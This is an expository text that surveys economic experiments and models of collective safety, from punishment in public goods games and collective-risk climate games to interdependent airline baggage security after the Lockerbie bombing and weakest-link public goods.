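By the 2020s, many experiments had found that peer punishment helped groups and many others that it harmed them, but the experiments differed in so many ways that it was hard to see why. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 parameters of the game at once, including the number of players (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the return on contributions, the cost and strength of punishment, and whether players could send each other chat messages. The study covered 360 experimental conditions and 7,100 participants, and compared otherwise identical games with and without punishment. In a first wave, the researchers spread 320 conditions across the range of possible games and ran most of them once. In a second, they ran each of 40 new, randomly chosen conditions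 8 to 12 times to check the findings from the first.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment in the first wave and from 74 to 82 per cent in the second. Alsobay and colleagues measured payoffs on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything, with no punishment or reward. For the four firms, a payoff of 80 would score 0 and 128 would score 1. On this scale, punishment lowered average payoffs from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave. The fall in the second wave, from 0.72 to 0.68, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The groups without punishment were already doing far better than Fehr and Gächter's, so there was less for punishment to improve.

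Results varied widely around these averages. In the first wave, payoffs rose by 43 per cent in one cluster of similar games, from 0.56 to 0.80, and fell by 44 per cent in another, from 0.78 to 0.44. In the second wave, results ranged from a rise of 29 per cent to a fall of 44 per cent. These are percentages of the score on the scale, and the changes in money are smaller. For the four firms, a rise from 0.56 to 0.80 would increase total earnings by about 11 per cent. The most extreme results are also partly due to chance. The researchers estimated that a little over a third of the variation between conditions reflected real differences in the effect of punishment, and the rest was sampling error.

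Whether punishment helped depended most on whether players could communicate. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled the information about communication, their best prediction model's error rose by 60 per cent, more than three times the increase from scrambling any other feature. Communication consistently made punishment work better. The researchers suggest players used the chat to agree on what they expected of one another and to coordinate who would punish, though the experiment did not test this directly.

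Other features made punishment more effective in some games and less effective in others. Longer games made it more effective only if players could communicate, and less effective if they could see one another's earnings. More time by itself may therefore not be enough, despite the hopeful result from the 50-round experiment. Starting everyone's tokens in the common pool, so that players had to withdraw what they wanted to keep, made punishment more effective when they could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to take everything or nothing. The option to reward others helped consistently, as did a higher return on contributions, though only slightly.

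The strength of punishment relative to its cost, which experimenters have studied a great deal, hardly mattered. Alsobay and colleagues caution that this may be a flaw in the model. The result also does not contradict Ambrus and Greiner, who found that severity mattered in long games and that its effect depended on how accurately players could observe contributions. Alsobay's players always saw the true contributions. All the games were also linear, so the results may not carry over to groups whose safety depends on their weakest member.

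The best model used the features of a game and the payoffs without punishment to predict payoffs with punishment in 20 new pairs of conditions. It explained 53 per cent of the variation, where 0 per cent means doing no better than predicting the first-wave average every time. The average forecast of 53 academic experts explained 2 per cent, and that of 500 laypeople explained 5 per cent. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model. With only 20 cases, the model's margin over the experts' average is uncertain, and its confidence interval just includes zero. The experts did no better than the laypeople, even though the game was simple and they knew all its rules. Participants came from the same online recruitment platforms throughout, so the forecasters did not have to allow for the differences between populations that Herrmann and colleagues had found.

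## Laboratory groups that must pay to avert a disaster

In the public goods games described so far, every contribution helps a little, whatever the others do. But some protection, such as a flood barrier, works only if people pay enough in total. Experimenters study this situation with the collective-risk game, in which a group must raise a target sum by a deadline. If the group succeeds, each player keeps the money they did not contribute. If it fails, the players may lose everything they kept. The common account pays no return, so the only reason to contribute is to avoid this loss, and contributions bring no benefit if the total falls short of the target.

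*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game with groups of six students. Each player received €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds, after seeing what the others had paid in the previous round. A group could reach the target of €120, half of its starting money, if everyone paid €2 every round. If the group fell short, its players lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the condition. When a group succeeded, its €120 went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so some players may have valued the cause as well as their own savings.

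| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Groups that reached the target | Payoff if everyone pays €20 | Expected payoff if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| **50%** | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| **10%** | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

### When paying is worthwhile

The groups that failed at 10 per cent acted reasonably. Six players who reach the target keep €120 between them, while six who pay nothing would keep €216 on average, so the group does better to take the risk. At 50 per cent both choices have the same expected value, and only a cautious player has a reason to prefer the certain €20. The group has a clear reason to pay only at 90 per cent.

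Suppose five players pay €20 each over the game, which makes €100, and p is the chance of loss if the group fails. The sixth can pay €20 and keep €20 for certain, or pay nothing and keep €40 with probability 1 − p. Paying less than €20 is worse than paying nothing, because the group fails anyway. The fair share is therefore an equilibrium when

20 ≥ 40(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.5.

Everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk. One player has only €40 and cannot reach the €120 target alone, so anyone who pays when the others don't loses the money for no benefit. At 90 per cent risk, the game is therefore close to an assurance game, with a good equilibrium and a bad one.

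However, there are many good equilibria, and the players may disagree about which they want. A player who pays c in total keeps 40 − c if the group succeeds, so paying is worthwhile up to c = 40p, which is €36 when p is 90 per cent. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* that the contributions do not have to be fair. Four players could pay €30 each and the other two nothing, and none of the six would gain by changing only their own contribution.

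The five groups that failed at 90 per cent risk missed the target only narrowly, and the incentives in the last round help to explain why. Suppose a group enters that round with €112, which is €8 short. Each player has about €21 left and would lose €19 of it, on average, if the group failed. Two players could close the gap by paying €4 each. Either would willingly pay if that decided the outcome, but each would rather someone else did. All six choose at the same time, so they may all hold back, as in the game of chicken.

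Players also tend to pay late. In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's computer simulations, in which players adopt strategies that have earned more, the strategy that spread at high risk was to pay nothing in the first half of the game and the whole fair share in the second. Because payments are limited to €4 a round, a player who does this cannot make up for a missed payment. Narrowly missing the target is the worst result. If each player pays €19, the group's payments total €114 and each player takes home €2.10 on average, about half as much as if nobody had paid.

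Success rates have varied a great deal since 2008. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, repeated the 90 per cent condition without mentioning the climate, and about two thirds of their 12 groups succeeded. The range is wider at 50 per cent. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, used groups of four and lowered the target in proportion. When players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4 each round, 91 per cent of groups succeeded, compared with one in ten in 2008. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that finer choices let players hold back a little without angering the others by paying nothing. The expected payoffs at 50 per cent are also tied, so a slight change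 in the players' caution or in their trust in one another can determine whether a group succeeds.

### Uncertainty about the threshold and about the loss

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they needed to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested groups that were unsure of this threshold and, separately, groups that were unsure how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about the size of the loss had no effect on it.

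In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how the degree of uncertainty about the threshold affects collective action. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below the threshold, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding, and then contributed once. Afterwards, a computerised wheel picked the threshold from a range in which every value was equally likely.

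| Possible thresholds, in chips | Groups that avoided the disaster | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| **150 exactly** | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | 4 of 10 for certain, and the other 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | 0 of 10 for certain, and 1 with a chance of 7% | 18% |

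The sudden drop between the second row and the third matches a prediction that Barrett and Dannenberg derived beforehand. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the group is on course for 150, withholding one chip brings on the whole €15 loss. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only 1/w, so it is worth 15/w to the buyer. A self-interested player contributes it only if

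15/w ≥ 0.95, or w ≤ 15.8.

A chip is worth €1.50 to its buyer when the range is 145 to 155, but when the range is 140 to 160 it is worth €0.75, which is less than it costs.

The group as a whole would still gain by contributing. With the widest range, each player ends with €30 if everyone contributes all 20 chips and €16 if nobody contributes, counting the €20 that each player received in a separate fund and could not spend on chips. But this is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who withholds the ten expensive chips saves €10 while giving up only €0.50 in returns and adding €1.50 to their expected losses. That player gains €8, and each of the other nine loses €2.

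An uncertain loss has no such effect. Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. A player who withholds the last chip still turns a safe outcome into a certain disaster, at an average cost of €15, and the uncertainty gives a cautious player more reason to pay. In an earlier theoretical article, Barrett concludes that a treaty needs no other enforcement when its members know the threshold and avoiding the disaster is worth enough to them, because the disaster is the penalty. He and Dannenberg argue that members need sanctions of their own when the range of possible thresholds is too wide for the threat of disaster to be enough.

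Players do even worse when they don't know how likely each possible threshold is. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) again used groups of six with €40 per player, and let players make non-binding proposals for the group's total before the first and sixth rounds. When players knew that the threshold was €120, all ten groups reached it. In a second condition, the threshold was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. In a third, a student who did not know the purpose distributed 52 balls among those 13 amounts, and a draw from the balls set the threshold, so neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds. Uncertainty about the threshold made contributions more erratic and generally reduced success, and groups did worst when the odds were unknown. Groups did better when some members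 committed money early.

Some of the failure in this experiment was reasonable. With 13 equally likely thresholds, a group that maximised its expected earnings would stop at €100 and accept a 54 per cent chance of disaster, because paying more would leave the players little to protect. Self-interested players would stop at a total of €40 or less.

An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews these experiments and reports that groups contribute more when they know a threshold exists somewhere than when damage increases gradually. But research that narrows the range may not help until it narrows it a great deal. In the chip game, narrowing the range from 100 to 200 down to 140 to 160 removes four fifths of the uncertainty but saves no group from disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg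 add that warning signs of an approaching threshold can be false or come too late to act on.

### A disaster at an unknown time

Groups may know how much they need to contribute but not the deadline. Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran two further conditions in which the number of rounds was uncertain. In one, the computer rolled a die after every round from round 8 on, with a one-third chance each time of ending the game. In the other, the rolls began after round 6 and the chance was one fifth. Both versions lasted ten rounds on average, and the target stayed at 120 units.

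Players paid more in the first five rounds when the ending was more uncertain, but groups succeeded less often when the game could end after round 6. A group that knows it has ten rounds needs to pay 12 units a round. It needs to pay 15 a round to be safe by round 8 and 20 a round to be safe by round 6, and six players can pay at most 24. Few people will pay close to the maximum before they know whether the others will do the same.

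Uncertain timing also made contributions less equal. Even in successful groups, fewer players paid exactly half of their endowment and more paid well above or below it. Players in these groups tended to pay more after a round in which the others had paid a lot, whereas players in the game with a fixed end paid about the same regardless. Early payments can therefore lead to more payments, although the differences are rough estimates because each condition had only 12 to 15 groups.

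Simulations give a further reason to pay early. In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018), each payment lowers the risk in every later round, and losses can occur more than once. Players who paid early did better than those who waited, except when players knew when the loss would come and could remove the risk by paying. When losses could recur, players contributed even if no single loss would ruin them. Most of the simulated games had only two players and at most four rounds.

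### Unequal wealth

The incentive behind the limit of 40p per player can leave poorer players with very little. At a 90 per cent risk, each player is better off paying up to nine tenths of his or her endowment than letting the group fail, so a player with €20 will pay as much as €18 if the others will not make up the difference.

For *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues ran the game with 324 members of the public at a fair in Barcelona. In the unequal groups, the six players started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. Every group, equal or unequal, reached the €120 target. But players who started with €20 gave about 71 per cent of their money and kept less than €6 on average, while those who started with €60 gave about 47 per cent and kept €32. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) also reports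 that the poor contributed disproportionately.

Other groups have coped less well with inequality. Vicens and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which groups with unequal endowments were less likely to succeed, though communication largely offset this effect. In another, by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues, cooperation fell when the rich players faced less risk than the poor. A wealthy company that expects to survive an accident that would bankrupt its smaller competitors has a similarly weak reason to pay.

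### Communication and perceived risk

Even very limited communication helps. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020), 351 students in Kunming played at a stated risk of 50 per cent. In some groups, players could answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target, and everyone saw the answers.

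| Players in the group | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | a little over 50% | over 90% |
| **7** | over 30% | about 60% |
| **11** | about 10% | about 20% |

The difference in the largest groups is about one group in eight, but Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern in two replications, one with players from 33 countries. Communication mainly stopped groups from giving up. Without it, groups that fell behind early usually fell further behind, while groups that could communicate kept paying and, if they failed, fell just short. The students who paid least seemed unaffected by what the others told them. Talk also did little in the chip game once the incentive to contribute had gone. More than four fifths of the players facing the widest range contributed less than they had pledged.

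A binding commitment is stronger than talk, but it can be too inflexible. Terrucha and colleagues had some players program a software agent to make all their payments, and the players could not change it during the game. When each payment had to be 0, 2 or 4, groups with agents paid more than groups without them but did not succeed more often. When players could choose from a finer range of payments, groups with agents succeeded less often than groups without them. People who decide round by round can make up a small shortfall at the end, which is hard to program in advance.

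Contributions also depend on how likely the players think the disaster is. In a mathematical model, Santos and Pacheco (2011) found that contributors die out when there is no risk, however many there are at the start. When the risk is high, cooperation can spread from fewer initial contributors. Milinski's results fit this pattern, but laboratory players form their own view of the risk even though they are told it. In Wang's experiment, players in the groups that could communicate answered a question about whether they would lose their money if the group failed. They answered yes 61 per cent of the time, although the instructions put the chance at 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that a little unwarranted fear may encourage people to act. No other groups answered the question, however, so the experiment does not show whether fear or communication raised these groups' contributions.

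### Rewards and sanctions

When few people believe in the danger, rewarding those who pay may work better than punishing those who don't. Góis, Santos and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (2019), using a model in which players copy those who earn more. A central body has a fixed budget for each group and spends it on bonuses for contributors or penalties for everyone else.

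In the model, the best policy pays rewards until half of the population contributes and then switches to penalties, mainly because of how the budget is divided. If only two members of a group of ten contribute, they share the whole bonus, which makes contributing attractive to the rest. The same budget spent on penalties would be spread over eight people and would barely hurt any of them. Once eight contribute, each contributor's bonus is small, but the penalty on each of the remaining two is large. When the risk is low, switching too late does less harm than switching too early.

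In most of the peer punishment experiments in the previous section, players paid for sanctions themselves. Góis and colleagues assume the money is already there. But someone has to provide it, and the people who doubt the danger will be the least willing.

### How far the results apply to technological safety

Safety engineers can seldom say how much spending would be enough. A company that doubles its testing budget doesn't know whether it has spent enough or is still far short, and neither do its competitors. On Barrett and Dannenberg's analysis, promises will probably break down in an industry this uncertain, and only a change in the payoffs will help. A technical standard that defines what counts as enough for every firm could allow promises to hold, but only if the danger actually falls sharply once firms meet it.

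There may be no threshold. Suppose that in the original game the risk fell in a straight line, from 90 per cent when the group pays nothing to zero when it pays €120, and that players could pay any amount. Self-interested players would then pay only about €4 each, leaving the risk above 70 per cent and each player with an expected payoff of about €10. If each paid about €19 instead, they could expect about €20. The expected payoffs would be the same if players faced a 90 per cent risk of disaster for missing a hidden threshold that was equally likely to lie anywhere from €0 to €120. A gradual risk and a hidden threshold therefore create the same incentive to free ride. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, likewise conclude that the shape of the risk curve strongly affects whether players can sustain cooperation.

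The experimenters also told everyone the same odds. In practice, firms and governments disagree about the risks of a technology by large factors, and a firm that profits from the technology has a motive to think it safe. Suppose three of six players believe that the chance of loss is 90 per cent and the other three believe it is 10 per cent. The first three will pay up to €36 each and the others up to €4 each, so the group can just reach its €120 target if the worried players give up nearly everything. With a fourth sceptic, the group can raise at most €88 and can succeed only by persuading or rewarding the sceptics. The game also leaves out the possibility that firms racing one another make the disaster more likely.

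Most of the players were students risking money that an experimenter had just given them. Their response to the risk of losing €20 can't show how a board of directors would weigh bankruptcy or deaths. Success at a 90 per cent risk ranged from half of the groups in 2008 to all of them in Barcelona, so none of these rates is a reliable forecast. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. For instance, the groups facing a threshold of 145 to 155 and those facing one of 140 to 160 were students at the same university playing under otherwise identical rules.

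Companies and states also act through people who answer to others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected representatives to play the collective-risk game for them and could vote them out afterwards. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who paid little and held out until fairer representatives made up most of the shortfall. Negotiators who do this serve their own side well as long as someone on the other side is willing to pay more than a fair share.

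## Airline baggage security: when one careless member endangers the rest

Pan Am Flight 103 exploded over the Scottish town of Lockerbie on 21 December 1988, 38 minutes after leaving London. According to an affidavit from the US Department of Justice, the bomb was in the forward cargo area. The explosion killed all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. US prosecutors allege that a conspirator put the suitcase with the bomb on an aircraft at Malta Airport, according to STV News' *Everything you need to know about the upcoming Lockerbie bombing trial*. The man they accuse of building the bomb has pleaded not guilty. The National (2026) reports that the evidence against him includes a telex about loading the bags of passengers who failed to board.

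*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 to illustrate a problem in which the risk to each member of a group depends partly on the precautions of the others. The suitcase containing the bomb travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to Heathrow, and nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or Heathrow. Even in 2002, El Al was the only airline that screened bags arriving from other airlines. As Kunreuther and Heal later wrote in The Washington Post, Pan Am could have prevented the crash only by inspecting every item that other airlines transferred to it.

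In the collective-risk game, the whole group suffers the disaster, whereas a bomb in a suitcase destroys one plane, which may belong to an airline that screened all its own passengers' bags. This possibility weakens each airline's reason to screen.

### Two airlines and four outcomes

Suppose two airlines each have an income of Y per trip and must decide whether to screen their own passengers' checked bags. Screening costs c and catches every bomb in those bags. An airline that does not screen has a probability p of losing a plane to a bomb in its own passengers' bags, which costs it L. It also has a probability q of passing on a bomb that explodes on the other airline's plane. Neither airline can screen transferred bags. The table shows the expected payoffs, with the airline on the left listed first.

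| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline screens** | Y − c, Y − c | Y − c − qL, Y − pL |
| **Airline does not screen** | Y − pL, Y − c − qL | Y − pL − (1 − p)qL for each |

The factor (1 − p) in the last cell reflects an assumption that two bombs do no more damage than one. A transferred bomb therefore adds to an airline's loss only if a bomb in the bags of that airline's own passengers has not already destroyed the plane.

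If the other airline screens, an airline gains by screening when c < pL. If the other airline does not screen, the condition is

c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, or c < pL(1 − q).

This limit is lower because screening saves the plane only if no bomb arrives from the other airline. Finally, both airlines are better off when both screen than when neither does if

c < pL + (1 − p)qL.

With p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and L = 1,000, the three limits are 100, 80 and 280.

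| Cost of screening | What each airline does | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 80** | Screens whatever the other does | No dilemma |
| **80 to 100** | Screens only if the other does | Assurance game |
| **100 to 280** | Does not screen, although both would gain if both did | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| **Above 280** | Does not screen, and both would lose if both did | No dilemma |

The cost of screening alone can therefore determine which game the airlines are playing. If a cheaper scanner cuts the cost from 150 to 90, the airlines can credibly promise each other to screen, and at 70 they need no promises. A government may thus achieve more by funding research into cheaper scanners than by spending the same money on getting the airlines to negotiate.

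The upper limit of 280 leaves out harm to people the airlines do not compensate, so screening can be worth more than 280 to society.

### How far the numbers matter

The range of costs with two equilibria runs from pL(1 − q) to pL, so its width is q times the upper limit. In the example q is 0.2, but no real airline has a one-in-five chance of receiving a bomb on a given trip. If p and q were both one in a million, the two limits would differ by one part in a million. Nearly every airline would then either screen whatever the other airline did or face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

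Computer networks fit the assurance game better, because a virus on one machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Kunreuther and Heal's formula implies that protecting one machine when the n − 1 others are unprotected is worth only (1 − q)^(n − 1) times what it would be worth if the others were secure. With q = 0.1 and 20 other unprotected machines, that is 12 per cent. There is therefore a wide range of prices at which an owner might pay for protection if everyone else did but refuse if nobody else did.

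Terrorists also choose their targets, which can widen the range for airlines too. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) consider attackers who turn to the airlines with the weakest security. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.15 for an airline that is the only one not screening, that airline has reason to screen at any cost up to 150. They expect this effect to encourage screening. However, they note that it could raise or lower the danger from transferred bags, and they assume that this danger falls as more airlines screen.

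The conclusion also changes if airlines can screen transferred bags. Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012), in *Interdependent Defense Games*, add a probability α that a transferred bomb gets past an airline that has invested in security. With this addition, an airline facing a careless partner gains by investing when

c < pL + (1 − p − α)qL.

If α is 1, security does nothing about transferred bags, and the limit when the other airline does not invest is 80, as before. If α is 0, security stops every transferred bomb, and that limit rises to 280. The limit when the other airline does invest is still 100, because there are no transferred bombs to stop. With α at 0 and a cost of 150, each airline would invest only if the other did not, as in the game of chicken, so assuring one that the other will invest would do harm by discouraging it from investing. In this example, once security stops more than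 a tenth of transferred bombs, an airline gains more from investing when the other does not.

Vaccination works in a similar way. Kunreuther and Heal point out that if people can catch a disease only from one another, and everyone else has had a fully effective vaccine, the last person doesn't need the vaccine. A regulator therefore needs to know whether a firm's precautions also protect it from other firms' mistakes before telling firms how careful their competitors are.

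### Tipping

In larger groups, a few members who change their behaviour can sometimes induce all the rest to follow, which economists call tipping. Consider ten identical airlines with the same p, q and L as before, where a transferred bomb is equally likely to go to any of the other nine. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, an airline with m careless partners gains by screening when

c < pL × (1 − q/9)^m.

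If none of the others screens, the limit is about 82, and it rises towards 100 as more of them do.

| Cost of screening | Other airlines that must already screen before one more will |
|---|---|
| **80** | 0 |
| **85** | 2 |
| **90** | 5 |
| **95** | 7 |
| **98** | 9 |
| **Above 100** | None will follow, however many screen |

If screening costs an airline 85, a government need only persuade two of the ten airlines to screen, and the other eight will follow in their own interest. At a cost of 95, it would have to persuade seven before the other three followed. Above 100, each airline does best not to screen even if all nine others do, so persuading some airlines does not lead the rest to screen.

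Tipping is easier when a single airline creates much of the danger. Heal and Kunreuther give an example with three airlines, one of which is five times as likely as either of the others to pass on a bomb. Each of the two safer airlines has a 0.1 chance of losing 1,000 because of its own passengers' bags. Screening costs each of them 85, but is worth only 71.25 to either if nobody else screens, and 75 if the other safer airline does. Once the dangerous airline screens, perhaps because a regulator has ordered it to, both others gain by screening at any cost below 90. If one of them had a cost of 97, it would screen only after the other did, because it would then no longer receive any dangerous bags. Heal and Kunreuther call such a sequence a cascade.

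The airline that endangers the others most is not always the most useful one to persuade, because the others' costs must also be close enough to the point at which they would screen. Heal and Kunreuther show that if each member spreads its risk evenly, the right ones to start with are those that create the most danger for others. They consider this assumption implausible for airlines, which transfer bags mostly to particular partners, but more realistic for computer networks.

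In *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, Kearns and Ortiz simulated airline investment in baggage security using 35,362 real reservations made on one day in August 2002, covering 122 airlines. They used passengers' connections to estimate how often bags were transferred between airlines, and let each simulated airline gradually adjust its investment to lower its expected costs. The small airlines soon invested fully. The 13 or so busiest stopped investing, because they received so many bags from others that screening their own did too little to protect them. When Kearns and Ortiz forced the three busiest to invest, all the others eventually invested too.

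Kearns and Ortiz used real travel data but assumed the risks, setting p at 0.01 and the cost of screening at 0.009 of the loss from an explosion. They accept that the risk is probably too high, but argue that the relationship between the numbers matters more than their size. With these values, however, an airline invests only if its chance of receiving a transferred bomb is below 10 per cent, so the busiest airlines in the simulation must have faced a greater chance than that. If all the probabilities and the cost were a thousand times smaller, every airline would invest without any help. The simulation shows that tipping can happen in a realistic network of connections, but it gives little reason to think that three real airlines could have tipped the industry.

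### Comparing the remedies

If screening costs between 80 and 280, each airline would welcome a rule that requires both to screen. If it costs more than 100, each would still gain by evading the rule, so the government has to inspect them. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that private inspectors backed by insurers could do some of this.

Fines and subsidies can produce the same result without a requirement. If screening costs 150, a fine just above 70 makes screening the better choice whatever the other airline does. A fine between 50 and 70 would only turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game, in which the airlines could still fail to coordinate. A subsidy affects the decision in the same way as a fine of the same size, but the government has to pay it to every airline that screens, whereas no airline pays a fine if all of them comply.

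Kunreuther and Heal calculate that an airline that had to pay for the damage from bombs it passed on would screen bags whenever screening cost less than (p + q)L, which is 300 in the example. But holding an airline liable requires establishing where the bomb came from. After Lockerbie, experts needed many months of forensic work to identify the suitcase and trace its route. Kunreuther and Heal think the cost of such disputes favours leaving each airline to bear its own losses unless another has clearly been negligent.

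Ordinary insurance does not solve the problem either, because each insurer pays for its own customer's losses, whoever caused them. If the other airline does not screen, an insurer that charges for expected losses can offer a discount of only 80 for screening. An insurer that covers both airlines can offer each a larger discount on the condition that both screen, because its expected payout per airline then falls by 280. Insurance can also make matters worse if insurers cannot tell whether a customer is careful, because an insured airline no longer bears the loss and may stop screening.

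Airlines could also organise the screening themselves. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association could have required its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that did not. Under a similar policy, its members already refused tickets from outside airlines that did not follow its fare rules. Refusing bags differs from most punishment in the laboratory because it protects the punisher. In the two-airline example, a screening airline that turns away the other's bags avoids an expected loss of 200, so it will carry out the threat if the connecting business is worth less than that.

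In the basic model, each airline can pay only for its own screening, but each would gain by paying for the other's. Screening costs 150 per airline. Screening its own bags saves an airline at most 100, while screening the other airline's bags saves it at least 180. This solution does not extend easily to a large industry. With ten airlines, one airline's screening saves each of the others only about 22, so none would pay 150 for it alone and they would have to split the cost.

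Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks*, study how firms in a network could divide the cost of security. One example is the 2013 European horse-meat scandal, in which contaminated meat from a supplier damaged the sales and reputations of retailers such as Tesco. A retailer can test everything it receives or help pay for better practices at its suppliers. In their model, firms that know only their own costs and precautions always have an incentive to share the cost of securing the whole network. If this information is public, cost sharing can break down, because a firm can see which partners are safe and benefit from their security without paying. Publishing safety records can therefore make it harder for firms to share costs, even though it can help them in an assurance game.

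### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The safety of a group such as airlines can depend on how spending is divided among its members, not just on the total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes three ways in which individual contributions can determine the amount of a public good. In the standard public goods game, the amount equals the sum of the contributions. A weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution, so any one member can limit it for everyone. A best-shot good equals the largest contribution, so smaller contributions add nothing.

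Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to show three ways a group's safety can depend on its members' efforts. If a single wall's strength comes from the builders' combined work, safety depends on their total effort. If attackers will climb the wall at its lowest point, safety depends on the weakest section. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best builder.

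Varian applies this to computer systems whose reliability depends on several programmers or administrators. To illustrate his analysis, suppose two firms share a system that works with probability 1 − e^(−x) when total effort is x, and each unit of effort costs 1. A working system is worth 10 to the large firm and 5 to the small one. If each firm acted alone, the large one would choose an effort of 2.30 and the small one 1.61.

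| How efforts combine | Large firm's effort | Small firm's effort | Reliability | Reliability with the best joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 2.30 | 0 | 90% | 93% |
| **Weakest link, best equilibrium** | 1.61 | 1.61 | 80% | 87% |
| **Weakest link, worst equilibrium** | 0 | 0 | 0% | 87% |
| **Best shot** | 2.30 | 0 | 90% | 93% |

When reliability depends on the firms' total effort, the small firm free rides completely, because the large firm already does more than the small one would choose to do alone. When reliability depends on the weakest link, neither can free ride, because a firm that does less also makes its own system less reliable. Any equal effort from 0 to 1.61 is then an equilibrium, with the upper limit set by the firm that has less to gain.

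Best-shot goods also have one contributor and one free rider, and Varian expects the contributor to be the firm with the most to gain. But the two firms in this example are in a game of chicken, because there is another equilibrium in which the small firm provides 1.61 and the large firm does nothing. Raising reliability from 80 to 90 per cent would be worth 1 to the large firm but cost it 2.30, because it could not build on the small firm's work.

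The order in which firms act also matters. When efforts add up, the large firm can move first, do nothing and leave the small firm to provide 1.61. This raises the large firm's payoff from 6.7 to 8 but lowers reliability from 90 to 80 per cent. With a weakest link, moving in turn helps because the first firm knows that the second will match its effort up to 1.61. Sequential public commitments therefore suit weakest-link goods but can encourage free riding when efforts add up.

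LoJack, a hidden device that helps the police find stolen cars, is a safety measure that works roughly as a sum. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so each additional device makes stealing any car riskier. Kunreuther and Heal cite an estimate by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt that owners who install LoJack receive less than 10 per cent of the total benefit.

Network security is close to a weakest-link good when a hacker can enter through one unprotected machine. So was the solvency of Barings, a British bank that collapsed because of one trader in its Singapore branch. The airline model is less extreme, since screening still protects an airline from its own passengers' bags when other airlines are careless. Research is often a best-shot good, because once one company publishes a way to prevent a type of accident, the others gain nothing by finding it again. Heal and Kunreuther note that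 firms may wait for someone else to solve a problem unless being first brings an advantage such as a patent.

If newcomers differ in how easily they can take care, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it easy, which improves a good that depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. It is also more likely to include someone who finds it hard, which makes a weakest-link system less reliable.

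The law has to account for these differences. When efforts add up, Varian finds that making the party who can improve reliability most cheaply pay for the others' losses produces the right result. This does not work for weakest links, because a firm that expects full compensation for any failure has no reason to take care, and its carelessness is enough to bring the system down. Varian recommends a negligence rule instead, under which a firm pays the other's losses only if it fell below a standard of care set by the court. Firms can also use that standard to identify which of the many equilibria to aim for.

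### Weakest-link groups in the laboratory

No one can free ride on a weakest-link good, but experiments suggest that how easily a group provides one depends on whether its members choose in turn or at the same time. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), players who moved in turn behaved much as the theory predicts for all three kinds of good, while players who chose at the same time made only partial progress towards the best outcome.

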